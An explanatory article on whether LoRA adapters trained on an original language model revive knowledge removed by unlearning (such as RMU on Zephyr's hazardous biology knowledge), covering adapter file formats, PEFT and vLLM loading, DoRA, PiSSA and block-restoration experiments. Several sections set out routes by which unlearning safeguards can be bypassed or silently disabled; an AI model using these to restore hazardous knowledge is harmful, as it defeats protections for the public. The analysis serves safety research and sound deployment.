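# Applying LoRA adapters trained on an original model to its unlearned version

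## What does it mean to put an old adapter on an unlearned model?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) customises a large language model without altering the model's own weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The user trains a small set of weight changes, called an adapter, and keeps it in a separate file. Machine unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book or facts useful for building a weapon. Putting an old adapter on an unlearned model means loading an adapter made for the original model onto a later version that the developer has put through unlearning.

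The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, unlearned hazardous knowledge about biosecurity and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B-beta, a public chat model with seven billion weights, and published the result. *Zephyr RMU*, the page that accompanies the new weights, reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The cybersecurity score fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Suppose a user had trained an adapter on the original Zephyr to draft replies to customers in a company's house style, and now loads that adapter on the unlearned version. The question is whether the biology score stays near 31% or climbs back towards 64%.

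As of December 2026, searches have found no published experiment that measures this directly, so the answer has to come from the arithmetic of weight changes and from experiments run for other purposes.

This situation is still mostly hypothetical. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes how it could arise commercially: a developer releases a model, people ask for their data to be forgotten, and the developer releases an updated version. The survey found no commercial product that openly offers unlearning. But researchers do share unlearned checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). One collection, *Unlearned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checkpoints on TOFU forget10*, holds eleven versions of a single model. Another release, shirasko's *qwen3.5-2b-rmu-baseball*, is a model trained to unlearn baseball.

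### What an adapter is

A language model is mostly a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by several large matrices of weights. Call one such matrix in the original model W₀, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data) may change every number in it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead left W₀ frozen and trained a change of a restricted form:

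h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

Here x is the layer's input and h is its output. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those to d numbers. The constant α scales the change. The whole change is D = (α/r)·BA, so the adapted matrix is W₀ + D.

An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix, less than 0.8% of the matrix's total. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention block, which cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

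Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so D is initially zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Each training step then adjusts A and B to lower the error of W₀ + D on the user's data. D is therefore a correction to W₀ in particular and isn't trained to suit any other matrix. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the reference page for the widely used adapter library PEFT, the adapter by default changes only the query and value matrices of each attention block, so D is zero everywhere else.

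*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists as an advantage of LoRA that users can exchange adapters without modifying the base model. This advantage concerns using many adapters with one base. Putting an old adapter on an unlearned model keeps the adapter and changes the base, and LoRA's design does not guarantee that this will work.

### Why the old file still loads

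The software allows the swap anyway. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, an adapter's weights file contains only the adapter's own parameters. Each parameter's name gives its place in the model, for instance "layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight" after a fixed prefix, and the loader uses these names to match each adapter matrix to the right matrix in the base model. A second file holds the configuration, which needs only the adapter type and the layers it targets. Hugging Face recommends recording the base model's name too, but loading does not depend on it. The example configuration has no checksum of the base weights.

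Some mismatches do stop the process. In a forum thread titled *Size Mismatch when loading Lora Adapter for Phi3*, a user posted the error that appears when a stored matrix has a different shape from the slot meant for it. Hugging Face tells users who enlarged a model's vocabulary before training to resize the base model in the same way before they load the adapter. A function in another library, PyTorch's *validate_missing_and_unexpected_for_lora*, works from lists of missing and unexpected parameter names. These are checks on names and shapes. Most unlearning methods change the values inside the matrices and leave names and shapes alone, so the unlearned model passes wherever the original would. (A method that inserts new layers into the model could alter the names, and then an old adapter may fail to load or may load only in part.)

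The base model an adapter is applied to depends on which function the user calls. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a function that reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration, fetches that model and applies the adapter to it. For a Zephyr adapter, this would fetch the original Zephyr. Another function attaches an adapter to whatever model is already in memory, which is how a user would knowingly put an old adapter on an unlearned model. A user could also do this unknowingly, because the configuration's field for the exact revision of the base model can be left empty, as it is in Hugging Face's own example. If a developer replaced the old weights with unlearned ones under the same name, an adapter with that field empty would be applied to the unlearned weights the next time somebody loaded it.

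### What unlearning does to the weights

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the task by splitting the training data in two. The forget set is the part whose influence should go, and the retain set is the rest. In practice the retain set is usually a sample of data on which behaviour should stay the same. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. The obvious way to get one is to train again from the start without that data, and the product of such a run, the retrained reference model, serves as the standard for success. (The word "reference" alone is a trap here: in this paper and many others it means the model *before* unlearning.)

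Retraining usually takes too much compute, which is why the other methods exist. It is practical in small benchmarks such as TOFU, where a model is fine-tuned on the biographies of 200 fictional authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Zephyr's knowledge of biology is spread through its original training data, so retraining would mean repeating that training without the hazardous parts. Researchers therefore have to rely on the drop in test scores instead of a comparison with a retrained model.

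U denotes the change that an unlearning procedure makes to W₀, so the unlearned matrix is W₀ + U. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) describes the common approach as minimising a forget loss on the forget set plus λ times a retain loss on the retain set, where λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. The main methods differ mostly in their forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest of these methods. Normal training raises the probability π(y|x) that the model gives to the right answer y after the prompt x; gradient ascent reverses this process on the forget set to lower that probability. Zhang and colleagues found that the updates stay just as large after the model has stopped giving the answer, so the model keeps changing until it produces gibberish. Adding a retain loss slows the damage, and the combination is called gradient difference. Of the eleven Llama checkpoints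 mentioned above, the two that use gradient ascent alone both diverged, and their output is degenerate. An adapter loaded on such a model would have little working ability to build on, whatever its effect on the forgotten knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to put in the missing floor. With π₀ for the original model's probability and σ for the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is an average over the forget set:

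L = −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ) ]

The method's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β), where π is the current model's probability for the example and π₀ is the original model's. At the start, π equals π₀ and the weight is 1. With β = 1, the weight falls to about 0.18 once π has dropped to a tenth of π₀, and it keeps shrinking as π falls further, so examples the model has already unlearned have little effect on later updates. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent.

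Fan and colleagues objected to the comparison with the original model, π₀, because some forget examples were barely memorised. NPO pushes the probability of these examples even further below its original level, while examples that are harder to forget are unlearned more slowly. Their variant, SimNPO, removes the original model from the formula. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a version with the loss −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −β · log p(y|x) − γ ) ], where log p is the average log-probability per token of the answer and γ is a margin.

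*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method behind Zephyr RMU, and the tests of hazardous knowledge on which Zephyr's scores fell. RMU works on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, rather than on output probabilities. In the formula given by Ren and colleagues, it minimises ‖h(x) − c·v‖² for text x from the forget set, where h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a fixed random direction and c is a chosen length. For text from the retain set, it minimises the distance between h(x) and the original model's activation at that layer. RMU thus maps dangerous topics to noise partway through the network, and the layers above receive input they can do little with. Only a few consecutive layers change, so U is zero in most of the model. Where U is zero, an old adapter is added to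 the original matrices, although the inputs to those matrices have changed from the edited layers upwards.

The last family needs no special loss. These methods fine-tune the original model on the forget data, which makes it *better* at the unwanted material, and record the difference in weights, Δ, called a task vector. Subtracting a multiple of Δ from the original weights gives W₀ − λΔ, so here U is −λΔ.

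### Suppression and removal

All of these procedures can make a model fail a test. Ren and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of the failure. Removal eliminates the knowledge from the weights, while suppression leaves some or all of it there but keeps it from reaching the output. They classify gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as methods intended to remove knowledge and RMU as one intended to suppress it, but argue that the methods intended for removal also mostly suppress it.

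Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU that supports this rather well. After unlearning by gradient ascent, researchers compared the model's activations on three groups of questions: about authors to be forgotten, about authors to be kept, and about invented authors the model had never been trained on. Since all the questions came from the same synthetic source, a model that had truly lost the first group should have similar activations for the first and third. Instead, activations for the kept and never-seen authors lay close together, while those for the forgotten authors were far from both, so the model still distinguished the authors it was supposed to have forgotten from those it had never seen. Ren and colleagues also report an attack with optimised prompts that recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge, and a comparison in which task-vector subtraction left the data even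 easier to extract than gradient ascent did.

However, recovering an answer under attack is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks. Some attacks numerically tune the model's input until it produces the answer, and Ren and colleagues cite a finding that this can produce answers the model never knew, in which case the attack itself supplied the knowledge. Adapters raise a similar doubt because they are also trained and can carry knowledge of their own.

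Unlearning most clearly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it when the developer stores the change in an adapter. *BLADE* (2026) keeps W₀ frozen and trains U as a LoRA change, so disabling the adapter restores the original model. The paper lists this as a practical benefit because it simplifies rollback. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) takes the same approach with a different kind of module, which initially has no effect and can be removed to restore the original computation. If the developer merges the change into the weights before publication, outsiders see one ordinary set of matrices with no adapter to disable, but subtracting U would still return W₀.

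An old adapter can restore knowledge that is gone from W₀ + U only if D contains that knowledge. If the knowledge is still in W₀ + U but blocked, D might also unblock it without containing any of it.

### Three operations that look alike

People speak loosely of "using a LoRA with" an unlearned model, and the phrase covers procedures with quite different consequences.

| Operation | Resulting weights | Training after the unlearning |
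|---|---|---|
| Transferring an old adapter | W₀ + U + D | none |
| Training a new adapter on the unlearned model | W₀ + U + D′ | yes, with W₀ + U in place |
| Merging the old adapter into the original model | W₀ + D | none, and no unlearned weights are involved |

Adapter transfer, the first row, is the subject here. D was fixed before U existed, so it cannot have adjusted to U. If D undoes the unlearning, the cause is either what D already contained or how the two changes happen to interact. The effect to look for is revival, the return of unlearned knowledge beyond what the model could have learned from the adapter's training data. An adapter trained on virology papers may raise any model's virology score through ordinary learning. If the customer-service adapter from the Zephyr example raised that score by twenty points, that would be revival.

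Unlike D, a new adapter D′ is trained on the unlearned model, so every training step can respond to U. If weakening the block helps with the new task, training can weaken it. This is a form of relearning, and it has revived knowledge in experiments. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this after further training on unrelated data. These results are about D′, and extending them to D requires an argument because D was trained without U.

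Merging means adding D to W₀ once and storing the sum as an ordinary model. Hu and colleagues introduced it to save computing time, and pointed out that one can get W₀ back by subtracting BA again. A merged model made before the unlearning still knows whatever the original knew, because the developer's later work never reached that file. Finding the knowledge there is no evidence about transfer. (A user can also merge an old adapter into the unlearned model. That gives W₀ + U + D in a single file, and apart from rounding it behaves like any other transfer.)

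With removable unlearning like that in *BLADE*, a user can accidentally end up in the third row instead of the first. Hugging Face's software can hold several adapters on one model, but its command for activating one disables the others. Suppose the developer ships the original weights plus an unlearning adapter, and the user adds the old adapter and activates it by name. This turns off the unlearning adapter, so the user believes the model is W₀ + U + D when it is actually W₀ + D, with all the original knowledge in place. To keep the unlearning, both adapters have to be active together, which practitioners call stacking. Anyone who reports that an old adapter undid a model's unlearning should first check which adapters were active.

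## What parts of the original model can an adapter file contain?

An adapter file usually contains no part of the original model, because a plain LoRA file holds only the matrices A and B. But some options in adapter software, which the user may have chosen without much thought, also store whole matrices from the original model. Loading such a file on an unlearned model overwrites the unlearned versions of those matrices. An adapter can also contain facts it learned from its own training data, even if the file has no copied weights.

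### What A and B record

An adapter is far too small to hide a copy of W₀. The training step shows what its numbers do record. Write s for the scaling factor α/r, x for the layer's input, and g for the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two matrices by

ΔB = −ηs · g(Ax)ᵀ and ΔA = −ηs · (Bᵀg)xᵀ

Every update to A is a column of numbers multiplied by xᵀ, so training changes the rows of A only along inputs that the layer received. This is approximate in practice, because common optimisers rescale each number separately. W₀ influences x and g, because both come from running the whole model, but the file does not contain W₀ itself. For the customer-service adapter, D shifts the layer's output in certain ways when the input resembles a customer's email.

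### Whole modules and biases

PEFT, the Hugging Face adapter library, has a setting called "modules_to_save" for modules that Hugging Face's LoRA page describes as trainable in addition to the LoRA layers. PEFT saves these modules in full with the adapter. One common use is to save the new output layer that the software adds, with random starting values, when a language model is adapted to sort texts into categories. Hugging Face tells users to list this layer because otherwise the file omits it and the next load creates a different random one. Saving this layer is harmless here because it was not in the original model and so does not restore any of that model's weights.

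The effect is different when the user lists a module that the original model already had. The usual candidates are the input embeddings, a matrix that turns each token into a vector, and the output head, which turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. PEFT trains a full copy of the module and puts that copy in the module's place at loading. If T is the change from training, the two kinds of content give different results on an unlearned model:

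LoRA matrices: W₀ + U + D

Saved module: W₀ + T

U does not appear in the second line, so the changes unlearning made to that matrix are lost, whatever the adapter's purpose.

Users can end up with such copies by accident. If a user applies LoRA to the embeddings or the output head, PEFT automatically stores the embedding layer as well. LoRA freezes the layers it adapts, so the stored copy should match the original embeddings. In a forum thread, *Addition of lm_head and embed_tokens layers to the lora adapter*, a user fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B asked why extra layers had appeared in the output. The training log contained a warning that PEFT had set the embeddings to be saved because their size had changed. Adding a single token to the vocabulary could cause this. PEFT can also train and store only the embedding rows for chosen tokens.

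These copies make an adapter file noticeably larger. Zephyr's output head is a 32,000 × 4,096 matrix, which takes about 262 megabytes at two bytes per number, while a rank-16 adapter on Zephyr's query and value matrices takes about 14 megabytes. Some other models use a single matrix for both the input embeddings and the output head. By default, PEFT treats the two as separate once the user saves one of them, so an old adapter could restore the original model's output head while leaving the unlearned input embeddings in place.

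A saved output head is also not an exact copy of the original model's head. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean text with a rank-16 adapter and measured how much its prediction error rose on English text and code. The error rose by 0.121 nats per token (nats measure error on a natural-logarithm scale) when the head was frozen, and by 2.820, about 23 times as much, when the head was trained too. Their explanation is that tokens absent from the new data get a small downward push at every position, always in the same direction, and the Adam optimiser enlarges these pushes into full-sized steps.

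In customer emails, the names of viruses and toxins are tokens of this sort, so a head saved with the customer-service adapter might make the model slightly *worse* at writing about hazardous biology. The effect would probably be much milder than in the Korean experiment, which used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. When Han and colleagues fully fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings prevented only 0.3% and 2.7% of the forgetting. A multiple-choice test scored on the answer letters could fail to detect the effect altogether.

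An adapter file can also contain the model's biases, which are vectors that layers add to their outputs after the matrix multiplication. PEFT can train these biases together with the adapter, and the trained values then replace the model's own. Hugging Face warns that after that, disabling the adapter no longer gives the base model's output. The option has no effect on Zephyr, whose matrices have no biases, but other models do have them.

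A saved copy of part of the original model can undo unlearning only if U changed that part. RMU, for instance, left Zephyr's embeddings and output head unchanged, so an adapter that stores them would put back what is already there, plus T. Methods that fine-tune the entire model may also change the head, in which case a saved copy removes that portion of the unlearning.

### DoRA and PiSSA

Two popular variants of LoRA take something from the original weights even when the user saves no extra modules.

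DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, treats the length and the direction of the weights separately. LoRA matrices adjust the direction, and a separate trainable vector sets the length. In PEFT, this vector has one number per row of the matrix, and Hugging Face stores it as an extra entry for each layer. If wᵢ is row i of the original matrix and dᵢ is row i of the LoRA change, the adapted row is

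mᵢ · (wᵢ + dᵢ) / ‖wᵢ + dᵢ‖

Training starts with each mᵢ equal to the length of wᵢ, so for a 4096 × 4096 matrix the file contains 4,096 numbers whose starting values were computed from the original model.

DoRA's magnitude vector can undo only the part of the unlearning change U that stretches or shrinks rows. On an unlearned model, the row inside the formula becomes wᵢ + uᵢ + dᵢ, where uᵢ is the unlearning change to that row. Dividing by the row's length and multiplying by mᵢ restores the length it had after training on the original model, but keeps its new direction. Suppose an original row is (3, 4), which has length 5, and, for simplicity, that the adapter's training changed nothing. If unlearning doubled the row to (6, 8), DoRA shrinks it back to (3, 4) and undoes the unlearning of that row. If unlearning rotated the row to (4, −3), which also has length 5, DoRA does not change it.

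A PiSSA adapter file contains much more of the original model. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, using singular value decomposition. Plain LoRA starts with D at zero, but PiSSA starts with the r largest pieces of W₀ in the adapter, as B₀A₀, and freezes only the remainder, W₀ − B₀A₀. Training then turns B₀A₀ into BA, so the file contains a trained version of the largest pieces of W₀. Hugging Face says that adapters of this type "are not easily swapped". PEFT can convert them to ordinary LoRA by computing D = BA − B₀A₀, which requires both the starting and the trained values.

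The result on an unlearned model depends on how the user saved and loaded the file. For example, suppose W₀ is a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, r is 1, and training changed the 10 to 10.5. BA then contributes 10.5 in the first position. The table gives the diagonal after loading the file on two unlearned versions, one with the 10 lowered to 6 and the other with the 1 lowered to 0.2.

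| How the adapter reaches the unlearned model | Unlearned diagonal (6, 1) | Unlearned diagonal (10, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to D and added | 6.5, 1 | 10.5, 0.2 |
| BA added to the whole unlearned matrix | 16.5, 1 | 20.5, 0.2 |
| Software removes the unlearned matrix's own largest piece, then adds BA | 10.5, 1 | 10.5, 0.2 |
| BA added to a stored copy of the original's remainder | 10.5, 1 | 10.5, 1 |

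Converting the adapter gives the same result as transferring an ordinary one, W₀ + U + D. Adding BA to the complete matrix counts the original's largest piece twice, which would probably damage the model badly. Adding BA to the original's remainder gives W₀ + D, which includes no unlearned weights.

The remaining row of the table is the interesting one. If P(M) stands for the sum of the r largest pieces of a matrix M, the result in general is

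W₀ + U + D − [P(W₀ + U) − P(W₀)]

The bracketed term is the change that unlearning made to the largest pieces, and loading the adapter subtracts it. In the example, this reverses the unlearning completely if U changed only the large entry, and not at all if U changed only the small one. In a real matrix with 4,096 pieces and r = 16, how much unlearning is reversed depends on how much of U affects the 16 largest pieces.

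Other initialization schemes, including OLoRA and CorDA, also alter the base weights before training, and PEFT has the same conversion for them. But an adapter can contain something computed from W₀ without restoring any of W₀. MiCA, a recent relative of PiSSA, fixes B to the directions of the original matrix's *smallest* pieces and starts A at zero. The product BA therefore also starts at zero, so D is still only a difference.

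### What the loading software looks at

When PEFT attaches an adapter, it treats the recorded name of the base model only as a label. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, discards the base model's name and revision when it reads the adapter's configuration. It keeps only the fields it has definitions for, such as the rank, the scaling constant and the target layers.

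The same code rejects adapters with saved modules, DoRA vectors or trained biases, because vLLM does not support these features. The forum user with the unexpected embedding layers had run into this restriction. It also blocks several of the adapters that could carry original weights, even though vLLM does not check at this point whether the base has changed. But vLLM also discards the setting that identifies a PiSSA adapter, so an unconverted PiSSA file can load as plain LoRA and produce the double counting shown in the table.

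### Facts from the adapter's own training data

Even a plain D can hold a good deal of factual knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 21,036 questions built from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The model never answered 14,373 of them correctly, whichever example questions came before them in the prompt. The researchers trained adapters on samples of these unknown facts, using rank 1, the smallest possible, on the three feed-forward matrices of each layer.

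An adapter trained on 500 new facts learned all of them, and one trained on 3,000 learned about 98%. Testing used the same questions as training, which was deliberate, since the aim was to see whether the facts had gone in. For Llama's dimensions, a rank-1 adapter of this kind has about 1.8 million numbers, or roughly 600 per fact. That is not a ceiling, because the experiment stopped at 3,000 facts. (Mixing in ten already known facts for every new one cut the result for 3,000 facts to 48%, which Pletenev and colleagues put down to slower learning rather than a lack of room.)

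These amounts are large compared with the size of the usual unlearning tests. The biology part of WMDP, on which Zephyr RMU's score fell, has 1,273 questions. TOFU's largest standard forget set has 400 question-and-answer pairs, though its answers are full sentences and DBpedia's are mostly names. An adapter trained on the forgotten material could contain most of it, and unlearning in the base model would not remove it from the adapter file.

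But an adapter may contain less than this if the original model already knew the material, because training changes weights in response to errors. In the gradient that Han and colleagues use, the push towards the right token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. At p = 0.99, the push is a hundredth of its maximum. An adapter trained on virology papers on top of a model that knows virology will therefore mostly record what that model lacked, such as newer findings or the style of the papers. The original model already had the knowledge that was later unlearned, so training probably stored less of it in D. This argument is weaker where the original model was unsure, and Zephyr answered only about 64% of the hazardous biology questions correctly before unlearning.

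Pletenev and colleagues also found that training an adapter changed the model's answers to questions the adapter's data had not covered. After training on a single new fact, about 3% of the questions moved to a better-known category and about 5% to a worse one. Some of these shifts occurred because the model fell back on a few answers that were common in the training data. A rise of a few points after loading an old adapter could be the same kind of shift.

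### Would putting original parts back be enough?

If an adapter file contained a piece of the original model from the region that unlearning changed, that one piece might restore much of the removed knowledge for some unlearning methods. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) measured the accuracy of three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B-beta on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions with some of the original model's blocks restored. A block is one complete layer of the network, including its attention and feed-forward matrices, and Zephyr has 32. The three versions were made with RMU, SimNPO, and ELM, which, like RMU, edits only a few consecutive blocks. The original model scored 0.650.

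| Unlearned version | Accuracy as released | With original blocks restored |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, three blocks edited | 0.303 | One block: 0.63, 0.62 or 0.47, depending on which |
| ELM, four blocks edited | 0.242 | Two adjacent blocks: 0.60 or 0.64 |
| SimNPO, whole model fine-tuned | 0.460 | Best single block: 0.55; best four: 0.62; eight: 0.62 to 0.64 |

For RMU, restoring a single original block recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. In the reverse experiment, putting one RMU block into the original model left accuracy at 0.64 to 0.66, and only putting in all three lowered it to 0.30. RMU's effect on these questions therefore depends on all three edited blocks, and restoring either of the first two removes almost all of it. SimNPO's change is spread over roughly eight to ten blocks, so restoring one block recovers less than half of the lost accuracy.

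The original parts may supply the biology knowledge themselves, so Sharma and Trivedi caution against concluding that the unlearned models had it all along. They checked this in a related experiment in which the original model handled the early part of the computation and the RMU model handled the rest. They gave the original model the answer options in a shuffled order. The combined model picked the letter that was correct in the shuffled order 61% of the time and the letter that was correct in the unshuffled order only 13% of the time, so the answer had come from the original model.

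However, that result depends on much more of the original than one block, because 29 of the RMU model's 32 blocks are unchanged from the original. Two different single blocks each recovered almost the full score, which would be odd if each contained the missing facts and makes more sense if the three edited blocks jointly disrupt the computation. Sharma and Trivedi also recovered some knowledge by intervening in the unlearned models alone. On 891 held-out questions, they raised RMU's accuracy from 0.310 to 0.489 and ELM's from 0.241 to 0.394, without lowering general knowledge scores. The unlearned models therefore still contained some of the knowledge, though these interventions did not recover all of it.

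Ordinary adapter files contain nothing close to a full block. One block of Zephyr has about 218 million numbers, while the rank-16 adapter described above has about 7 million for the entire model. The modules that users save, embeddings and output heads, are at the two ends of the network, far from the blocks that RMU and ELM edit. For SimNPO, too, most of the change that mattered was in the middle. The "modules_to_save" setting accepts other modules, so a user could have saved a matrix from one of the edited blocks, but the copy would also include any changes from the adapter's training. A plain D could have a similar effect only if it offset enough of U in those blocks, which depends on how the two changes align.

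### When the unlearning is itself an adapter

So far, U has been part of the published weights, but some researchers publish it as a separate file. HCAI-Lab's *Unlearning Checkpoints* is a collection of LoRA adapters trained to unlearn material from OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. Many of them target one of 24 topics, such as health, politics or travel. Each adapter has rank 8, applies to the four attention matrices of every layer, and takes up about 34 megabytes. According to the loading instructions, users download the ordinary OLMo-3-7B first and then attach the adapter.

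Anyone who uses such a release has the complete original model on their own machine. Hugging Face provides a command that disables an adapter in order to run the base model, and others that unload or delete it. Any of these brings the original back exactly, as removing the modules in *BLADE* and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* does. (Trained biases would spoil this, for the reason given above.)

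When the unlearning is stored as an adapter, an old adapter can undo it by taking its place, without having to counteract it. A house-style adapter for OLMo-3-7B records the name of the original model, and so does the unlearning adapter, because no separate unlearned model exists. Loading the house-style adapter onto the model it names therefore produces W₀ + D, with no sign that anything was unlearned. PEFT also has a function that replaces a loaded adapter with a new one but keeps the old one's name. It raises an error if the two adapters are incompatible, for instance because they target different layers, but adapters with matching settings would pass. A server could then still list an adapter called "unlearning" that contains the house style.

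Serving many users at once can also expose the original model's knowledge. PEFT can process a batch of requests in which each request specifies its own adapter. Hugging Face's example sends some requests through a French adapter, some through a German one and the rest through the base model. If the unlearning adapter and the house-style adapter replaced those two, requests specifying the unlearning adapter would run on W₀ + U, requests specifying the house-style adapter would run on W₀ + D, and the rest would run on the original model with all its knowledge.

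To have both changes in force, the operator can combine the two adapters into one. Placing their matrices side by side does this exactly:

[B₁ B₂] · [A₁ ; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Here the semicolon means that A₁ is stacked on top of A₂, and each adapter's scaling factor is already included in its matrices. The ranks add up, so a rank-8 unlearning adapter and a rank-16 house-style adapter combine into one of rank 24. vLLM rejects adapters above the server's maximum rank, so a server with a limit of 16 would reject the combination even though it accepts each adapter alone. PEFT's other ways of combining adapters can keep the rank lower, but some only approximate the sum. Hugging Face's example combines two adapters with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and an operator who copied those values would apply the unlearning at reduced strength.

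A developer can avoid all of these problems by merging U into the weights and publishing only the merged weights. Every adapter is then applied to W₀ + U, but the developer loses the easy rollback that made a separate file attractive.

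## When would adding an old adapter cancel the unlearning?

Adding an old adapter to an unlearned model gives the weights W₀ + U + D. This restores the original weights only if D = −U, meaning the adapter exactly reverses the unlearning in every matrix. A house-style adapter won't do that, but part of D may still reverse part of U, and in a network with many layers a partial reversal can have a large effect.

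### The one exact case

An old adapter can cancel the unlearning exactly if the developer unlearned by subtracting a task vector V, the weight change from fine-tuning on the forget set, so that U = −V. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard form of the method. If the developer trained V as a LoRA adapter and somebody still has the file, loading it onto the unlearned model gives W₀ − V + V = W₀, apart from rounding.

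Adding V cancels the unlearning only if it is added at the same strength at which it was subtracted. If the developer subtracted only half of V, adding all of it gives W₀ + 0.5V, and the model probably knows the forget set better than it did at the start. Plain subtraction also damages what the model should keep, so Cai and colleagues' own method first multiplies each number in V by a separate weight between 0 and 1, which is larger where the forget set matters more than the retain set. Adding all of V back after this weighted subtraction overshoots the original model everywhere. In a TOFU experiment, they found that most of the 30 largest entries of −V pushed in the direction that raises the error on the retain set, so adding V back would tend to improve retained knowledge too.

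An old adapter could cancel the unlearning only if it was trained on the forgotten material itself, such as the biographies of the TOFU authors. Even then, training on the same data from a different random initialization would produce somewhat different weights, so the cancellation would be incomplete.

An old adapter is less able to cancel other kinds of unlearning. When unlearning fine-tunes whole matrices, U usually has a much higher rank than an adapter, so a rank-16 D can at best remove the 16 largest rank-one components of U in each matrix. D is also zero in any matrix that the adapter does not target. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran RMU on a test of hazardous knowledge and let it change one feed-forward matrix in each of three layers. PEFT's default adapter changes only query and value matrices, so it would not change any of the weights that this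 unlearning changed.

### Measuring partial cancellation

The part of U that an adapter reverses is the cancelled share:

c = −⟨U, D⟩ / ‖U‖²

Here ⟨U, D⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. The share is 1 if D = −U and 0 if the two changes have no overlap. A negative share means the adapter pushes further in the direction of the unlearning.

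This example uses a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The input e₁ = (1, 0) represents a question about forgotten material, and the first output (the forget output) measures how strongly the model gives the forgotten answer. Let U = −0.9·e₁e₁ᵀ, which lowers the forget output for e₁ from 1 to 0.10. The adapter is D = 0.5·vvᵀ with v = (0.6, 0.8), so its rows are (0.18, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32).

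| Weights | Forget output |
|---|---|
| W₀ | 1.00 |
| W₀ + D | 1.18 |
| W₀ + U | 0.10 |
| W₀ + U + D | 0.28 |

The top-left entry is the only one that is nonzero in both U and D, so ⟨U, D⟩ = −0.9 × 0.18 = −0.162. Dividing by ‖U‖² = 0.81 and changing the sign gives a cancelled share of 0.2, which means the adapter restores a fifth of the 0.9 that unlearning removed.

The adapter would add the same 0.18 to the original model or any other version of this layer, because (W₀ + U + D)x − (W₀ + U)x is always Dx. A purely linear layer can only add the effects of unlearning and the adapter together, so whatever the adapter contributes to the forget output was already in the adapter, and this is not revival.

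The cancelled share can be written as cos × ‖D‖/‖U‖, where cos is the cosine of the angle between D and −U. In the example, this is 0.36 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.2. An adapter cancels more if it points more directly against U or is larger relative to U. For two unrelated random changes to a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the cosine typically has a magnitude of around 1/4096 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If D and U were equally large, the adapter would reverse or strengthen the unlearning by about 0.02%. Real weight changes are not random, but this estimate shows how little cancellation to expect by chance.

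### How a small change can restore the whole answer

Networks are not purely linear. Suppose unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and strengthens a signal that suppresses it. The model gives the full forgotten answer when the signal is at most 1, and none of it when the signal is above 1. Suppose also that the adapter lowers the signal by 0.2.

| Weights | Suppression signal | Forget output |
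|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 0.3 | 1 |
| W₀ + D | 0.1 | 1 |
| W₀ + U | 1.1 | 0 |
| W₀ + U + D | 0.9 | 1 |

The adapter reverses only a quarter of the increase in the signal, but this restores the whole output. The adapter doesn't change the original model's answer and need not contain that answer, so this is revival in the full sense. The revival also depends on how narrowly the unlearning succeeded. If unlearning had raised the signal to 2, the same adapter would lower it to 1.8 and restore nothing.

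There is evidence of something like this signal in real models. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron in a language model by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores work against it. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the positive scores should have shrunk. In Llama 3.2 3B, most of the standard methods mainly made the negative scores more negative and left the neurons that supported the answer largely in place.

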